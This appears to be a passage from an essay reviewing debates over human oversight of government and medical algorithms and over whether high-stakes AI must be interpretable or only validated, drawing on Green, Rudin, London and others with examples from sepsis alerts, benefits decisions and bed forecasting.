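The FDA's exemption, the warnings in Loomis and Article 14 all rest on the assumption that a person who knows enough about an AI system's output can judge when to reject it. Ben Green challenges this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some of these policies restrict decisions made without human involvement. Others require that people be free to overrule the algorithm, or that their involvement be "meaningful", for instance by requiring them to understand how the algorithm works.

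Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they rely on algorithms too much or too little, with or without explanations. Requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the promise that staff will catch its mistakes, then blame them when they don't.

Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

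*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes several purposes a human can serve besides catching errors, including giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing down a process that would otherwise move too fast. A caseworker who meets a family can hear facts that are missing from the file, even if the caseworker is bad at spotting faulty scores. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but not to rely on them as a safety check.

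Other defenders answer that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and suitable intentions. Many overseers in experiments where oversight failed lacked at least one of these. For example, a radiologist looking at a heat map has little information about whether the model is wrong.

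A pilot scheme in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, offers some evidence that human review can change outcomes. In six states, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians had reviewed them. If the clinicians left the AI's approvals alone, they approved about 58% of the requests it had not (22 of every 38). These figures show that staff don't always defer to a machine when their job is to review its decisions, but not whether the clinicians were right or whether an explanation from the software helped them.

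The defenders are right that oversight can work under good conditions, but a hospital or agency can test whether it has those conditions. Green's demand for evidence is therefore compatible with their view, and stricter than current law. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively but gives no method for measuring this. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing. A stronger rule would require developers to report how often typical operators accept the system's wrong outputs and reject its correct ones.

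## Must a high-stakes system be explainable, or only shown to work?

Some researchers think a hospital does not need to explain an AI system to its nurses if it can show that they make good decisions with it. Others think serious decisions call for models whose workings people can understand, or that organisations owe people reasons for decisions however accurate the system is.

### Using only models that people can read

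Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because a perfect one would be the model itself. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which 10% it gets wrong, and so can't fully rely on it in any given case.

Even an explanation that predicts a model's output well may give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case. Programs that predict reoffending mostly use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. A simple model that uses race can therefore imitate their scores fairly well. Journalists at ProPublica built an approximation of this kind and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, in which case a defendant who relied on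 ProPublica's model would be challenging the wrong thing. (The scores could still be unfair, as those of the cost-based health algorithm were.)

Rudin also denies that black boxes are usually more accurate. One readable alternative to COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had similar error rates to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. If staff enter 1% of items wrongly, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain a mistake.

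Rudin argues that such simple models do well because many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. That is plausible, but developers have to check it for each task. Readable models also help developers find faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the results and correcting the data produced larger gains.

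This case is strongest for data in rows and columns, where each input already means something, such as a patient's age. Later comparisons mostly support it there. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that readable models lost only a little accuracy on 16 drug-research tasks. But the neural network in *XNNTab* (2025), designed to be easier to interpret, beat simpler readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. Readable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones designed to keep models small were much slower.

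In *BAM*, Koike (2026) shows that how much a more flexible readable model improves on a weighted sum depends on the data. For predicting diabetes, a weighted sum had an AUC of 82.5%, and an additive model with curves for pairs of inputs reached 83.1%. For predicting bicycle rentals, the weighted sum's typical error was 142 rentals, compared with 100 for an ordinary additive model and 49 for one with pairs. A developer who tried only the weighted sum on the rental data would have badly underestimated how accurate a readable model could be.

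But Koike warns that the best additive models often have such irregular curves that nobody can check them against knowledge of the subject. Koike's own version allows only 15 simple shapes, and its error on the rentals was 66. So even among models that count as interpretable, those that people can check can be less accurate.

The argument doesn't extend easily to images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful. For images, Rudin proposes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as a sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. The network actually uses these comparisons to reach its answer, and early versions were about as accurate as ordinary networks. But a person still can't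 follow how it measures similarity. Medical researchers have hardly tried such designs, according to *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*. Rudin's paper also predates today's language models and offers no readable substitute for them.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems reasonable even for images, because it requires only a comparison. Without that comparison, a hospital can't know how much accuracy, if any, it gains by using a black box.

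### Testing the system instead of explaining it

The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view. He argued in 2019 that medicine often succeeds without good causal models, so accuracy should come before explanation (recounted in Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026, *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients can benefit from both because there is good evidence that they work.

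Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London therefore trusts a tested result more than a plausible explanation, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease.

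London also argues that the pneumonia model was right that patients with asthma were less likely to die, given the care they normally received. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. On this view, regulators should approve an AI system for a particular task, as they approve a drug for a particular condition. That is sensible, but in this case researchers noticed the problem by reading a rule that a model had learned. A trial that sent patients home on the model's advice could also have revealed it, but only by putting those patients at risk.

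*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion based on the weaknesses of existing explanation methods. It recommends thorough validation and warns against requiring clinical AI to be explainable. Ghassemi also worries that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

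One reply is that a doctor can't tell from a trial's average whether the patient in front of them is an exception. Suppose an AI is right for 95% of patients overall, but for only 60% of the one in twenty who have a rare condition. A doctor who knows only the 95% figure has no reason to trust the AI less when treating someone with that condition.

Drug trials report averages too, but doctors usually know something about how a drug behaves. If the kidneys clear it from the body, a doctor can guess that it will be dangerous for a patient with kidney failure, even if no such patient took part in the trial. So partial knowledge of a mechanism can help doctors spot patients for whom the average result doesn't hold. An explanation of an AI's output could do the same, if it accurately reflects how the AI produced that output and the doctor recognises the warning.

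Diagnostic models also differ from drugs like aspirin in that they may become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. London accepts this and wants hospitals to keep auditing their systems. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) goes further, arguing that even rigorous validation can't prevent people from losing control of AI, and that explainability research is the main protection against this.

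There have been few good trials of medical AI, so a hospital that wants proof that a system works, instead of an explanation of its decisions, may find that neither is available. *AI in Medicine* (2025) cites a review that found only 86 randomised trials of medical AI, more than two thirds of which were too small or had questionable methods.

### Giving reasons because people have a right to them

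Suppose a benefits agency stops payments to 10,000 families and 98% of those decisions are correct. The other 200 families have lost money they were entitled to. A family that doesn't know what the agency relied on can't show that it is one of the 200. This is a reason to explain the decisions even if explanations don't make the agency more accurate on average.

Human decisions can be opaque too. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* observes that doctors sometimes rely on intuition when admitting patients to intensive care, and that expecting more of AI may be a double standard. But *AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out that a patient can question a doctor about the parts of a decision that matter to them. The doctor may not remember or admit the real reason, but the patient still has a chance to correct a mistaken fact.

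Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, expect the problem to grow as AI improves. If a system becomes more accurate than doctors, they will have a professional duty to align their judgements with its conclusions, even though they can't understand how it reaches them. This duty is hard to reconcile with letting patients make informed choices. For example, a patient who would rather stay mobile than live a little longer needs to know which of these goals a treatment recommendation was meant to achieve.

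*The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* says that explaining the whole calculation is neither feasible nor necessary, and suggests giving people the main factors or those that decided the result.

However, an unfaithful reason doesn't help anyone contest a decision. The published version of *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) gives the example of a manager who turns down a proposal by citing a real lack of money, but is actually worried about how the change would affect their own role. Lack of money is a good reason to say no, but the manager would still say no if the money turned up, so the stated reason doesn't show what would change the decision. Similarly, a family might be told that its benefit stopped because of missing payslips when the score really depended on its address. The family could send the payslips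 and be refused again.

This objection makes the right to reasons harder to satisfy, but doesn't defeat it. When Rudin wrote, it was unclear whether European law required explanations to be faithful. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment has since moved the law toward requiring this. An interpretable model is the simplest way to meet that standard. But even a faithful explanation may not be enough. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

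### Replacing explanations with other checks

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and dozens of colleagues, including Ghassemi, propose having experts verify AI systems instead of giving users post-hoc explanations. They compare users to patients, who rely on prescriptions without understanding pharmacology because they trust qualified doctors and pharmacists.

Their practical proposals include standard tests for each field, expert review panels, certificates that record how a system performed under controlled conditions, and audit trails. Experts would also work with the system directly and give it feedback. Developers would still use tools such as SHAP to find faults, but nobody would present the results to users as the reasons for a decision.

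One of their arguments is that if an explanation is complete and faithful, people can understand the model itself, so a separate explanatory model is unnecessary. If the explanation is incomplete, its relationship to the black box needs explaining, and so does that explanation, without end. The second half isn't convincing. Drivers can use a road map without a second map to explain it, as long as they know what it leaves out and how often it is wrong. Developers can at least partly measure both for an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues make the related point that scientists learn a lot from simplified models that are literally false.

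Afroogh and colleagues argue that keeping the explanations and having experts check them would only add an expert's endorsement to a false account. They are right if the experts only judge whether an explanation sounds sensible, but not if someone tests it against the model.

Afroogh and colleagues' proposal still needs people who understand what they are monitoring. If a system's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% after a hospital changes its laboratory equipment, a chart will show the fall but not its cause. Somebody also has to choose the right thing to measure. Checking the cost-based health algorithm against costs would have suggested that it worked well for Black patients. Afroogh and colleagues partly accept this by reserving model analysis for developers, but a hospital would then depend on the developer to find out what had gone wrong.

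It is also unclear how much the experts would verify. Certifying a system in advance doesn't solve the problem of exceptional patients, while checking every output takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save. One replacement that Afroogh and colleagues recommend is evaluative AI, which in Miller's version shows a doctor the evidence for and against each option. Many people would call that an explanation, so their proposal departs less from the field than they suggest.

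### What the disagreement turns on

| Question | Kind of question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does explanation cost accuracy? | Empirical | Comparing the best readable model with the best black box on the same task |
| Can operators use explanations to spot errors? | Empirical | Trials that include wrong advice, with and without explanations |
| Do reasons have value in themselves? | Moral | Argument about what organisations owe people |

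Explainability might reduce accuracy only when an interpretable model replaces a black box. Adding a heat map to a finished network doesn't change its predictions. The brain-tumour review found no significant difference in accuracy between studies with and without explanations, but most of the explanations were heat maps, so the finding is weak evidence about whether interpretable models are less accurate.

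Most trials offer little evidence that explanations help people spot an AI's errors. Hatherley and colleagues cite an exception by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heat maps than with the AI's output alone, and were better at overruling the AI when it was wrong. More results like this would weaken the case for relying on validation alone. Rudin's case would be largely unaffected, because it depends on whether explanations are true and whether black boxes are needed.

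No experiment can show whether reasons have value in themselves. Someone could believe that a family deserves to know why it lost a benefit even if no appeal ever succeeded. A survey could measure how many people agree, but not whether they are right. However, researchers could test part of the argument about contesting decisions by measuring whether wrongly refused families win more appeals when they get faithful reasons.

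### A triage alert, a benefits decision and a national forecast

Hospitals should judge an alert that nurses use to decide whom to see first mainly by how well it performs in tests. They handle many cases and soon learn how most of them turn out, and a nurse can examine the patient. Suppose 1,000 patients a year develop sepsis, and a black box catches 80% of them while a readable model catches 78%. The readable model would miss 20 more patients a year, which is hard to justify unless it lets staff find and fix faults that do more harm. If both models catch the same number, the readable one is the better choice. Patients should still hear the reasons for their treatment, which a doctor can give after examining them.

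A benefits decision is different because a family that meets the rules is legally entitled to the benefit, whatever the agency's average accuracy. The agency should be able to state the facts and the rule that actually decided the case. Its data are mostly in rows and columns, so an interpretable model will often be nearly as accurate as an opaque one. If the agency can't accurately explain a model's refusals, it shouldn't use the model to refuse anyone. Using a model only to choose which files staff examine is less drastic, but the agency still needs to know which factors determine the choice, as the Dutch system's use of nationality showed.

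Suppose a health ministry uses AI to forecast how many hospital beds the country will need next winter. The forecast isn't a decision about any one person, so an individual right to reasons matters less. But testing it is slow, because ten years provide only ten winters, and perhaps none with a pandemic. The forecast can also change the outcome. If it predicts high demand and ministers respond with a vaccination campaign that works, the forecast will look wrong. Officials therefore need to know the forecast's main assumptions, such as the expected vaccination rate, so that they can tell when it no longer applies.

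Rudin describes how, during the 2018 wildfires in California, Google displayed air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter that rated the air as good, while other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. People could see that something was wrong without an explanation, but the model was secret, so outsiders couldn't find out why it had failed or whether it would fail again. A ministry can avoid this by comparing its forecast with simpler ones and insisting that its own analysts can inspect the model.
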